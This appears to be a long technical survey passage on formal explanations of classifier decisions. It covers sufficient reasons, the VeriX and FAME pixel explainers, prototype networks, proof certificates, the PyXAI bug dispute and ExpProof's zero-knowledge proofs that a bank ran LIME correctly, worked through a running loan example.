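The fewest-features problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features such that holding them fixed keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other features take. Like some of the fairness tests discussed earlier, it combines a search for a set with a check over every way of filling in the other features. The problem is harder for networks than for trees because the check alone is already hard for a network, whereas a program can check a tree quickly by looking at the paths to other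 decisions.

Someone who uses a decision tree can get an exact reason at once, though it may not be the shortest. Someone who uses a network may have to run up to one hard query per feature just to get any sufficient reason. These are worst-case results, and many queries are still easy, as the example with two hidden units shows, but nobody can promise Ana an answer by a given date.

Bassan and colleagues report a more encouraging result about explanations of a model's average behaviour. They score each set of features S. The score for a single decision is the probability that a random applicant who matches the original applicant on the features in S gets the same decision. Averaging this probability over all applicants gives the score for the whole model.

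We can compute both for Ana's original bank, counting all sixteen possible applicants equally. The model refuses ten of the sixteen, so Ana's score is 62.5% with no features in S. If S contains only her steady income, her score falls to 25%, because the model approves most applicants who have one. The whole model's score rises from about 53% to 81%, because the model always refuses applicants without a steady income.

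Adding a feature to S never lowers the score for the whole model, so if dropping any one feature pushes the score below the threshold, dropping several can't bring it back up. The deletion algorithm can therefore stop once it can't drop any single feature. Adding a feature can lower Ana's score, though. With a threshold of 60%, {steady income} fails and the empty set passes, so checking one feature at a time can miss a smaller reason.

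Bassan and colleagues prove that, when the average is taken over a set of recorded cases, one can find such reasons quickly for any model that computes its answers quickly, including neural networks. For a single decision, the problem remains hard. A bank could use the reason for the whole model to learn which few features settle most of its decisions. But it can't send that reason to Ana as an explanation, because at a threshold of 80% it is {steady income}, which counted in her favour.

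### Keeping a prediction fixed while pixels vary

The exact methods above ask what happens when a dropped feature takes any value at all. For images, that is a very demanding question, and researchers have made it easier by allowing each pixel to change only slightly. For an image x and a limit ε, a set X of pixels is now sufficient if

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in X, then the prediction stays the same.

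VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) finds such sets with the deletion algorithm. It ranks the pixels by how much changing each one affects the network's output. Starting with the least sensitive, it tries to free each pixel by letting it vary by up to ε together with the pixels already freed. For every pixel that stays in the explanation, the verifier has found a slightly altered image that gets a different prediction.

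Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to handwritten digits, traffic signs and images from an aircraft taxiing on a runway. For the aircraft images, the network outputs a number instead of a class, so the verifier checks that the number stays within a stated distance of its original value.

An improved version, VeriX+, tests half of the remaining pixels at once and splits the group only if the test fails. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports its performance on four networks, two for digits and two for traffic signs. Two of the four are fully connected, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The other two are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image, and have two filter layers and a hidden layer of 20 neurons. The digit networks were right 94% and 96% of the time. The sign networks were right 86% and 90% of the time, and had to recognise only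 the ten most common kinds of sign. VeriX+ took an average of 14 seconds per image on the simplest network and about three minutes on the slowest.

### Freeing many pixels at once

The order in which VeriX tests pixels affects the length of the explanation and the time needed to compute it. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

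Their program, also called FAME, avoids this by freeing pixels in batches. Pixels that pass a test separately cannot always be freed together. Greg, for example, would still have been admitted if he had lacked either his work experience or his earlier application, but not if he had lacked both. FAME therefore uses linear bounds to calculate how much each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead over each rival, and adds up these reductions for the whole batch.

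In one of the paper's examples, the winning class has a guaranteed lead of 10 over one rival and 20 over another. Freeing pixel a could reduce the first lead by up to 2 and the second by up to 8, pixel b by up to 7 and 4, and pixel c by up to 3 and 3. FAME starts with c, which could reduce either lead by at most 30%, and then adds a. Together they could reduce the leads by up to 5 and 11. Adding b could reduce the first lead by up to 12, which is more than the guaranteed 10, so b stays fixed for now.

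The bounds are loose if every pixel may vary, so FAME calculates them assuming that only a limited number of pixels change, and frees no more than that number. It then recalculates the bounds with the freed pixels included and looks for more pixels to free. When it finds no further batches, it tests the remaining pixels one by one, still using only bounds. The resulting explanation is true of the network, but it may contain pixels that an exact verifier could remove. Running VeriX+ afterwards can remove these.

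| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

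These are averages for images whose prediction can change if all the pixels vary. Pixels were allowed to change by up to 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. FAME was faster on every network, by a factor of 25 on the last. Its explanations were smaller than those of VeriX+ on three networks but larger on the fully connected sign network, although the paper says they are consistently smaller. FAME's explanations can be smaller even though only VeriX+ guarantees that no pixel is superfluous, because an explanation with no superfluous pixels isn't necessarily the smallest possible.

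Boumazouza and colleagues also measure how far FAME's explanation could be from one from which no pixel can be removed. They use quick attacks that search for an altered image with a different prediction. If an attack succeeds when one more pixel is freed, that pixel has to stay. Pixels for which no attack succeeds might be superfluous. The fully connected digit network had 44 of these on average, and the convolutional one had 104. These figures seem to be upper limits, since VeriX+ then removed only about one and nine pixels respectively. On the convolutional sign network, VeriX+ removed none and took over two minutes to establish this, which was most of the computing time.

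The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues explained is a ResNet, a type of deep network in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. It has five convolutional layers and two others, and sorts the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network, while FAME finished on all 100 images. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a network.

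The explanations are still very long. Without recalculating the bounds, FAME could free only about 6 of an image's 1,024 pixels. With recalculation, it freed an average of 476 and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper also reports an average of 241 for the full procedure, which should free at least as many, and doesn't explain the difference. In either case, more than half of the image remains in the explanation, and nobody knows how much of it an exact verifier would remove. The network also had an advantage because it was trained to handle changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the same limit that the explanations use. It is a small benchmark network for testing verifiers, and the bounds would probably be looser in a deeper one.

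### What these proofs say about safety

Suppose a car's network recognises a stop sign, and a verifier proves that 300 pixels are sufficient for this. The proof covers only images in which those 300 pixels have exactly the same values and no other pixel changes by more than ε. If the car moves forward by a metre, practically every pixel changes. Rain, a sticker or a different camera would also take the image outside the proof, so it probably covers few, if any, other photographs.

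The guarantee is more useful when the explanation is empty, meaning that no pixel has to stay fixed and the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of the original. This property, usually called robustness, protects against sensor noise and against attackers who can alter an image only slightly. The best result for safety therefore doesn't show which pixels mattered. The averages in the table leave out images with empty explanations.

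The choice of ε affects the length of the explanation. A set of pixels that is sufficient for one ε is also sufficient for any smaller ε, and if ε is small enough, the explanation for almost any image is empty. An engineer can therefore get shorter explanations by lowering ε, which weakens the guarantee. Because ε is part of the specification, premise 3 requires someone to justify it by the disturbances that the system will meet. The experiments mostly took their values of ε from earlier work.

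A robust prediction can still be wrong, as Gisolfi recognised. For example, a verifier might prove that a network would still mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign after any slight change to the image.

The explanations are also hard to use. A list of 280 pixels out of 784 is precise, and researchers can display it as a pattern on the image, but it doesn't show whether the network recognised a closed loop or a horizontal bar. Two researchers could disagree about what the same pattern means. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that pixels are the wrong level of description for people, and that formal explanations should refer to larger parts of the image.

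### Formal explanations that refer to prototypes

Some networks are designed to explain their decisions with examples. ProtoPNet, the best known, learns a set of prototypes, each taken from a part of a training image. Given a new image, it scores each prototype by its similarity to the closest-matching part of the image, and combines these scores to choose a class. It then shows the user the prototypes with the highest scores.

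Soria and colleagues show with an invented example how this can mislead. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Score in the image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
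| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying scores by weights gives 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses royal. If the network shows only the top prototype, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. But in another image the two emperor prototypes might score 6 and 7, with everything else unchanged. The royal beak prototype would still have the highest score, so the explanation would be the same, but the network would choose emperor by 137 to 115.

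They fix this by adding prototypes in order of score until the decision is certain. Once the explanation includes the neck patch, which scores 3, we know that no omitted prototype can score more than 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor's beak and the black back each score 3 and the royal's crest scores 0. Emperor then gets 81 and royal gets 95, so royal always wins. The full explanation is that the image shows a clear royal beak and a faint emperor neck patch, and that no other prototype scores higher than the patch. The explanation has to mention the patch, even though it counts against royal, because its low score limits the scores of the omitted prototypes.

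The program doesn't need a solver because it only computes the worst case from the weights. Its check covers every image whose scores fit the explanation, however different the pixels are, so it isn't limited to small changes. It can handle large networks because it never examines the part that turns pixels into scores.

Soria and colleagues trained one such network on each of seven image datasets. The ten highest-scoring prototypes were usually not enough to guarantee the decision. On average, a guarantee required 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for pets, 239 for birds and 897 for CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. They conclude that nearly all the original explanations from these networks were misleading, and that most of the provable ones are too long for people to read.

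A second method uses the distances between prototypes. If part of an image is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from another, the part can't be close to the other one. This reduced the average for CIFAR-10 from 41 prototypes to 9 pairs, each made up of a prototype and a part of the image. But for birds the average was more than 10,000 pairs, because there were 49 parts and many more prototypes.

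Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. For cars, explanations averaged 141 prototypes when the network was wrong and 12 when it was right. A system could treat a long explanation as a warning sign without anyone reading it, although this would have to be tested against simpler signs of uncertainty.

The labels in the penguin example only help the reader. Training produces fragments of images, and the method does not prove that a high score for the "royal's beak" fragment means the image contains a beak. The formal proof connects the scores to the decision, but people still have to judge whether the scores match what they see in the image.

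### Checking concepts while the system runs

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, give up both proof and readability to automate the check. They define a concept as whatever the members of certain classes share and other classes lack, so nobody has to describe the shared feature. Their experiments use one concept for each pair of classes, so a dataset with ten classes has 45 concepts, nine of which apply to each class. Those for dogs include "dog or cat" and "dog or truck".

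An extra output layer, added to a trained network, detects the concepts. Whenever the network makes a prediction, a program compares the detected concepts with those of the predicted class. If the network predicts "dog", all nine dog concepts should be present and the other 36 absent. Otherwise the program flags the prediction as unreliable. For CIFAR-100, which has many more concepts, the program tolerates a few mismatches.

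| Dataset | Accuracy overall | Predictions that passed | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92% | 70% | 99% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 84% | 65% | 30% |

People also found the flagged images harder to classify. They named the right class for 91% of the CIFAR-10 images that passed and 83% of those that failed.

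Nanda and colleagues tested the check on images they had altered with four standard methods to make the network misclassify them. On the clothing data, the check flagged at least 99% of these images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged at least 98% for three of the methods but only 41% for the fourth, and on CIFAR-100 it flagged about half. An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool the concept layer as well, but on CIFAR-10 this took changes about 17 times as large. People noticed these larger changes 85% of the time but did no better than guessing on ordinary attacks.

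Nanda and colleagues also tried a way to predict errors that takes less computation than the check. They adjusted the network's own confidence scores to match its accuracy more closely, then used those scores to accept the same share of predictions. The accepted predictions were about as accurate as those the check accepted, but the concepts made attacks much harder.

It is also doubtful whether the concepts explain anything. The layer that chooses the class doesn't use them, so a network can detect every dog concept and still have chosen "dog" for some other reason. A pass shows that two outputs of the same network agree, which is closer to a cross-check than to a faithful explanation in the sense of premise 1. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that people may not recognise the concepts and that the method has no theoretical guarantees, and they advise care before using it where lives are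 at stake. The method's practical advantage over the proofs is that it runs on whatever image the camera delivers, including those no one thought to include in a specification.

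## Certificates and the programs that check them

A sufficient reason is faithful by definition, but Ana receives the output of a program, and a bug in that program can make it print a false rule that looks just like a sufficient reason. Someone therefore has to check the output, and how hard this is depends on the claim being checked.

### Confirming that a decision can or cannot change

Suppose the bank tells Ana that it would have approved her if she had had a guarantor. Anyone with access to the model can enter her details with a guarantor added and confirm that the model approves her. These altered details are a complete certificate, no matter how the bank found them. Fairify and HyFair disagree about two networks, and running Fairify's counterexamples through those networks could settle the disagreement in the same way.

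No single run can confirm that the model refuses everyone with a missed payment and no guarantor. When there are too many applicants to try, the certificate has to be a proof of unsatisfiability, which shows that no applicant could break the rule. For Ana's rule, such a proof has seven lines:

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not approved, or no missed payment, or a guarantor | The model |
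| 2 | Missed payment | The rule |
| 3 | No guarantor | The rule |
| 4 | Approved | The supposed exception |
| 5 | No missed payment, or a guarantor | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | A guarantor | Lines 5 and 2 |
| 7 | Nothing left | Lines 6 and 3 |

The last three lines each use a step called resolution. If one line contains a statement and another contains its opposite, we cross out both and join what remains with "or". Line 7 has no options left, so it can't be true, and the supposed exception can't exist.

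A checker replays the proof from top to bottom. It confirms that the first four lines match the model and the question, that each later line follows by resolution, and that the last line is empty. It never has to search, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

This proves that the two conditions guarantee the decision. To prove that neither can be dropped, we also need two counterexamples. The model approves an applicant with a steady income, no missed payment and no guarantor, so the missed payment has to stay in the rule. It also approves an applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and a guarantor, so the lack of a guarantor has to stay too. A full certificate for a sufficient reason with k features therefore consists of one proof of unsatisfiability and k counterexamples.

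For a small tree ensemble, the proof can be a few additions. In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) explain why a model classifies a flower as *Iris setosa*. The model has two trees for each of three species and chooses the species with the highest total score. The flower's petal length of 1.4 cm is enough to give *setosa* a score of 0.723 and *virginica* a score of −0.416. The score for *versicolor* also depends on other measurements, but its two trees can contribute at most 0.361 and 0.280, a total of 0.641. *Setosa* therefore has the highest score whatever the other measurements are, so petal length is a sufficient reason for the classification. In larger ensembles, adding up each tree's maximum often gives a total that no real input can reach, so the solver has to check many cases instead.

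### The dispute over PyXAI

PyXAI, a Python library developed by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, computes sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for decision trees and tree ensembles. Their paper *PyXAI* describes these explanations as faithful because the library works from the model itself instead of treating it as a black box. But in November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* that PyXAI gave incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they tested. Some of its supposed sufficient reasons didn't guarantee the decision, and others did but included unnecessary features.

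The developers replied in PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*. They admitted one bug, which affected random forests that choose between two classes. PyXAI had not properly implemented the rule for breaking ties when equal numbers of trees vote for each class. Suppose two of four trees vote to approve an applicant. If the forest refuses when there is a tie but the explainer counts a tie as an approval, the explainer could report that certain features guarantee approval even though the forest refuses somebody who has them. The developers fixed the bug and argued that such cases seem infrequent in practice and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

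They attributed most of the other discrepancies to a different definition of explanation. Their example is a random forest that decides whether to give a patient a medication. It approves the patient if

(older than 5 ∧ not older than 30) ∨ (older than 5 ∧ not vaccinated).

The patient is 25 and unvaccinated, so the model approves.

Huang and colleagues use the usual definition, in which a reason is a set of features fixed at the patient's values. Fixing the age at 25 is enough, because the model then approves whether or not the patient is vaccinated. Fixing only the vaccination status isn't enough, because the model refuses an unvaccinated three-year-old. The only sufficient reason is therefore {age = 25}, and any explanation that also mentions the vaccine contains an unnecessary feature.

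PyXAI instead builds reasons from the conditions that the trees test. Three of these are true of the patient: older than 5, not older than 30, and not vaccinated. "Older than 5" isn't enough by itself, because the model refuses a vaccinated 40-year-old. The other two aren't enough even together, because an unvaccinated three-year-old meets both. But "older than 5" together with either of the others guarantees approval, so PyXAI finds two reasons:

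- older than 5 and not older than 30
- older than 5 and not vaccinated

Huang and colleagues would count the second reason as an error because age alone is enough. Under PyXAI's definition it is correct, because removing either condition would make it false. The model approves every unvaccinated patient over 5, so the explanation is faithful in both cases, and the only disagreement is about whether it is minimal.

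The developers argue that their reasons are more useful for finding faults in a model. A doctor who reads that the model recommends a medication "because the patient is 25" may see nothing wrong. If she reads "because the patient is older than 5 and not vaccinated", she can see that the model would also give the medication to an unvaccinated six-year-old, which may contradict a medical rule she knows.

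The definitions differ even more for contrastive explanations. The usual definition gives {age}, which is true but leaves out which ages would change the decision (26 would not). PyXAI gives two alternatives: being 5 or younger, which is impossible for a 25-year-old, or being both over 30 and vaccinated, which is possible.

The PyXAI developers' other defence is that two wrong contrastive explanations in the critics' paper disappear when the program takes into account constraints between features, such as the fact that anyone older than 30 is also older than 5. A program that treats the three conditions as unrelated could report that the model's approval of an unvaccinated 40-year-old would change if "older than 5" became false while "older than 30" stayed true.

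The reply about definitions seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it leaves the size of the remaining problem open.

The developers write that using their definitions "changes the picture a lot", but they give no new error counts. Their defence about constraints is weaker. An explainer could always include the rule that nobody over 30 is under 5, because it follows from arithmetic, not from knowledge about patients. If users can leave that rule out and get a false explanation, the guarantee depends on how users configure the explainer.

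Later versions corrected other errors. PyXAI's *Release Notes* for version 2.0.0 describe a problem with XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees. XGBoost adds a starting value to the trees' scores in every prediction, and recent versions store this value differently. PyXAI misread it, which led to wrong predictions and explanations. A proof of unsatisfiability wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the proof would have been about a formula that misdescribed the model. A simpler test, comparing the decisions of the formula and the original model on the same inputs, could have caught it.

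### Explainers with a proof of correctness

One way to avoid such bugs is to prove that the explainer itself is correct. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotonic classifiers in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023), using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a human-written proof. Coq can then turn the verified algorithm into a runnable program, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand and risk adding a mistake.

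A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature's value can never lower the resulting class. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a master's course where a higher exam mark can help an applicant but never hurt. Ana's bank also fits the definition if we count a clean payment record, a steady income and a guarantor as higher values.

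For such models, the deletion algorithm doesn't need a solver. To test whether some features can be dropped, the program runs the model twice, once with all of them at their lowest values and once with all of them at their highest. If both runs give the same decision, so does everything in between. For Ana, leaving aside her sex, the runs look like this:

| Feature to drop | Decision at the lowest values | Decision at the highest values | Result |
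|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | Refuse | Refuse | Leave out |
| Payment record | Refuse | Approve | Restore |
| Guarantor | Refuse | Approve | Restore |

The program returns the missed payment and the missing guarantor, as before. The method runs the model only twice per feature, so it is fast if the model is fast.

But the guarantee depends on the classifier being monotonic. Suppose a bank refused people with very low or very high incomes and approved those in between. Both runs could end in refusal, and the program would wrongly drop income from the explanation. Hurault and Marques-Silva also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers, but many trained models belong to neither family.

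*Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) addresses listing explanations, again focusing on monotonic classifiers. For random forests, the developer rozlynd has published *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, a program also proved correct in Coq. The project is unfinished, and the current program evaluates a forest defined in its own source code.

That program follows Marques-Silva's definition of a correct explanation, so it wouldn't settle the argument about the 25-year-old patient.

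### Proofs from neural network verifiers

Verifiers for neural networks are usually too complex to prove correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier produces a proof with each result and a smaller program checks that proof.

We can use the network with two hidden units from the previous section to show what such a proof contains. Its scores are A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂, and its second unit is h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Suppose x₁ is 0.55 and x₂ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. To prove that B is always less than A, the verifier assumes the opposite, that B − A = −2h₂ is at least 0, and considers two cases.

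If the second unit is on, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂. The proof for this case is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2h₂ ≥ 0 | 1 | −2h₂ ≥ 0 |
| h₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 2 | 2h₂ − 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 |
| x₁ − 0.55 = 0 | 2 | 2x₁ − 1.1 = 0 |
| 0.5 − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 | 1 − 2x₂ ≥ 0 |

When we add up the last column, the variables cancel, leaving −0.1 ≥ 0, which is false. If the unit is off, x₁ must be at most x₂, but x₁ is 0.55 and x₂ is at most 0.5. Both cases are impossible, so the network always chooses class A.

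Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints like these contradict one another. Finding the multipliers can take a lot of computation, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

In a larger network, the cases form a tree that splits again whenever the verifier has to consider another unit as on or off. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the checker goes through this tree, confirms that every split is correct, and tests the multipliers at the end of each branch. Verifiers also compute narrower ranges for some units along the way. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how the proof stores each new range with the multipliers that justify it.

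Recording the proof adds little to a verifier's running time. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof recording to the verifier Marabou and measured an average increase of 5.7%. Checking the proofs took longer than recording them, but less time than solving the original problems.

Memory can be a greater problem because the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. The same result can have several proofs, so it may be possible to find a shorter one.

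In the 2022 version of Marabou, the proofs also didn't cover preprocessing, which Marabou does before it starts recording. A mistake in preprocessing could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem, much like PyXAI's misreading of XGBoost.

Marabou's original checker is part of the same software and uses the same kind of approximate arithmetic that makes verifiers unreliable. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker, written in Imandra, a language that also lets programmers prove facts about their code. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and its developers used Imandra to prove that its core accepts multipliers only if the constraints have no solution. Marabou's proofs must first be converted into a form this checker can read. The developers proved on paper that the conversion works, so that step still relies on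 people having checked the mathematics.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network in use, which rounds its calculations and may decide a very close case differently.

For a digit image whose sufficient reason has 280 pixels, a full certificate would contain one proof and 280 altered images. The altered images are easy to run through the network, so most of the difficulty is in the proof.

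### Training examples as a proof

*Proofs as Explanations*, by Blum and colleagues (2025), proposes certificates about what the right answer is, whereas the certificates described above are about what a model does. Each one is a small set of training examples that, under certain assumptions, proves the label of a new case.

Suppose that a bank records two features of its customers, monthly income in thousands and years in their current job. Three past customers, with the values (2, 2), (6, 2) and (4, 6), all repaid their loans. A new applicant has an income of 4 and has been in her job for 3 years. If we draw the three customers as points, she lies inside the triangle between them. In fact, her values are a weighted average of theirs:

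(4, 3) = ⅜ · (2, 2) + ⅜ · (6, 2) + ¼ · (4, 6).

A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results and a constant. It predicts repayment if the score is above zero. The applicant's score is therefore the same weighted average of the three customers' scores. If all three are above zero, hers is too. Every linear classifier that is right about the three customers must therefore predict that she will repay.

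The same argument works with more features. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull, which in this example is the triangle. A theorem by Constantin Carathéodory shows that if a point lies in the convex hull of a set of points in d dimensions, it also lies in the convex hull of at most d + 1 of them. A bank with 20 features and a million past customers would therefore need to show at most 21 of those customers. A checker only has to confirm that the weights aren't negative, add up to 1, and produce the applicant's values.

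Blum and colleagues also allow for wrong labels in the data. Let H be the set of classifiers that might be correct, such as all linear ones, and let b be the largest number of examples that might have the wrong label. A set of examples S is a b-robust certificate that a case x has the label y if

- at least one classifier in H makes at most b mistakes on S, and
- every classifier in H that makes at most b mistakes on S gives x the label y.

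Without the first condition, a set that no classifier fits would count as proof of any label, because it would satisfy the second condition trivially.

With b = 1, the three customers are no longer enough, because a classifier could be wrong about one of them and also predict that the applicant will default. But if she is also inside a second triangle, formed by three other customers who repaid, the six customers together are a certificate. One error can affect only one of the triangles, and the other still proves that she will repay.

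A certificate's guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the correct classifier belongs to H. If repayment doesn't follow a linear rule, some people inside the triangle might default, and the applicant might be one of them. Two customers with identical features can also have different outcomes, for example because one fell ill, and then no rule based only on those features can be right about both. Increasing b allows for a few such cases, but the bank has to decide how many to allow, and a higher b requires more evidence in each certificate.

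Some applicants have no certificate. Someone with an income of 9 lies outside the triangle, and a linear classifier can be right about all three customers and still predict that she will default. Adding more past customers might extend the region to include her, but the more features there are, the more likely an applicant is to be unusual in some combination of them.

The labels may also record the wrong thing. If they show which customers earlier loan officers approved, rather than who repaid, the same three examples would prove only that a linear rule matching the officers' decisions would approve the applicant. If the officers discriminated against women, a certificate could prove that a refusal matches their decisions, but that would not make the refusal fair.

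## Explanations from models that are kept secret

If Ana's bank keeps its model secret, she can't run the model or replay a proof about it. The bank also writes the explanations of its refusals. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an applicant could use an honest explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank has an incentive to send one that she can't contest. Research has shown that the owners of secret models can make popular kinds of explanation misleading.

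Ana could collect decisions and explanations for many applicants and check whether they are consistent. But one customer can rarely collect enough, and Yadav and colleagues object that this approach puts the whole burden of proof on her. They would rather have the bank attach a proof to each explanation.

### Committing to a model and proving a refusal

The bank first needs to tie itself to one model without publishing it. It feeds the model's weights and a random number into a one-way function and publishes the resulting string, called a commitment. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the bank can't find other weights that produce the same string. Without the random number, a rival could guess the weights and see whether the strings match. If everyone sees the same string, every proof that refers to it is about the same model, as premise 4 requires. But the bank has to publish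 a new string whenever it retrains the model.

The bank must then prove statements about the committed model, and for this it can use a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose that the bank gives 6 points for a steady income, −4 for a missed payment and 4 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. These are the same decisions as under its original rule. The pass mark is public, but the weights are secret. Ana has a steady income, a missed payment and no guarantor, so she scores 2. A simple protocol lets the bank prove this:

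1. Before anyone applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights (6, −4, 4).
2. When Ana applies, the bank makes up random weights, say (3, 8, −5). It publishes a commitment to them and tells her what she would score under them, which is 3 + 8 = 11.
3. Ana picks a random number, say 2.
4. The bank multiplies its real weights by 2, adds the random ones and sends her the result, (15, 0, 3).
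5. Ana computes her score under these mixed weights, 15 + 0 = 15. It should equal 11 plus twice the score the bank claims she has, and 11 + 2 × 2 is indeed 15.

Ana also has to know that the weights the bank mixed are the ones it committed to. Some kinds of commitment let her check this, because anyone can combine the two published strings into a commitment to the mixed weights and check the bank's mix against it.

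Suppose the bank lied and Ana's real score is 6. Her score under the mixed weights would then be 11 + 2 × 6 = 23, and the check would fail. To hide the lie, the bank would have to misreport the 11 by an amount that depends on Ana's number, before it knows that number. If she picks from an enormous range, it has practically no chance. The mixed weights don't give the real ones away, because the random weights mask them. (For the mask to be perfect, the numbers have to wrap around like the hours on a clock.)

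This protocol still reveals Ana's score. More elaborate ones reveal only the decision, work for far more complicated models and need just one message from the bank. All zero-knowledge proofs have three properties: an honest bank can always convince Ana, a dishonest one has a negligible chance of convincing her of something false, and she learns nothing except that the statement is true. In theory, such a proof exists for any statement that someone with the right secret data could check quickly, but even a fairly simple statement can take a lot of computation to prove.

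### Proving that the bank ran LIME correctly

ExpProof applies these tools to LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the instance. The bank can then prove to an applicant who receives LIME's weights that it explained the same model that refused her, drew the copies at random and fitted the formula properly, all of which she would otherwise have to take on trust.

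If the bank drew the random copies alone, it could keep drawing new ones until they produced an explanation it liked. In ExpProof, the bank commits to a secret number in advance, and Ana sends a random number with her application. Their sum is a key, which a fixed function uses to generate all the copies. The bank can't predict Ana's number or change its own, so it can't control the key. The proof shows that the copies came from this key and that the committed model produced the output for each one.

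Fitting the formula is an optimisation problem, and repeating the whole calculation inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow. ExpProof checks the solution instead. Take a case with one weight w, where the problem is to minimise

½(w − 1)² + 0.2|w|.

The first term measures how badly the formula fits, and the second is a penalty that keeps weights small. The bank reports w = 0.8, which gives a total of 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18. To show that no other weight does better, it supplies a second number v between −0.2 and 0.2. For every such v and every w, the total is at least v − ½v². (This follows from adding the inequalities ½(1 − w)² ≥ v(1 − w) − ½v² and 0.2|w| ≥ vw.) With v = 0.2, this lower limit is also 0.18, so the reported weight is the best one. Checking the solution takes only a few multiplications, however long the bank took to find it.

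The difference between the reported total and the lower limit is called the duality gap. ExpProof accepts a small gap because its software works with whole numbers and has to round. The size of the permitted gap is public. A permitted gap of 0.02 would let the bank in this example report any weight from 0.6 to 1.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three income and credit datasets, using 300 altered copies per explanation. With standard LIME and neural networks that had two layers of 16 units, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and about 0.12 seconds to verify, and was no larger than about 13 KB. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

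Yadav and colleagues also looked for variants of LIME that need less computation. LIME can draw its copies from a uniform distribution or a bell curve, and it can give nearby copies more weight or treat all copies equally. They measured fidelity, the share of points near the instance for which LIME's formula and the model give the same decision. Fidelity did not differ greatly among the four variants, and the error bars overlapped considerably, although averages over 50 instances might not reveal a small loss from using less computation. On the dataset with the most features, the bell curve did slightly better. They favour the bell curve with equal weights.

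If all the copies near an applicant get the same decision, LIME has nothing to learn from them. A further variant, BorderLIME, first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model around that point. Its explanations were at least as faithful as those of standard LIME, and sometimes more so, but the proofs took about four times as long to generate:

| Model and method | Generating the proof | Verifying it | Size |
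|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

The forests had only five or six trees.

An ExpProof certificate shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's output is faithful. The LIME explanations that a solver refuted in the tests described earlier could all have come with valid proofs that LIME produced them. ExpProof also can't help if the bank designed the model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require a proof about how the bank trained the model, and they present ExpProof as one of several things a trustworthy explanation needs.

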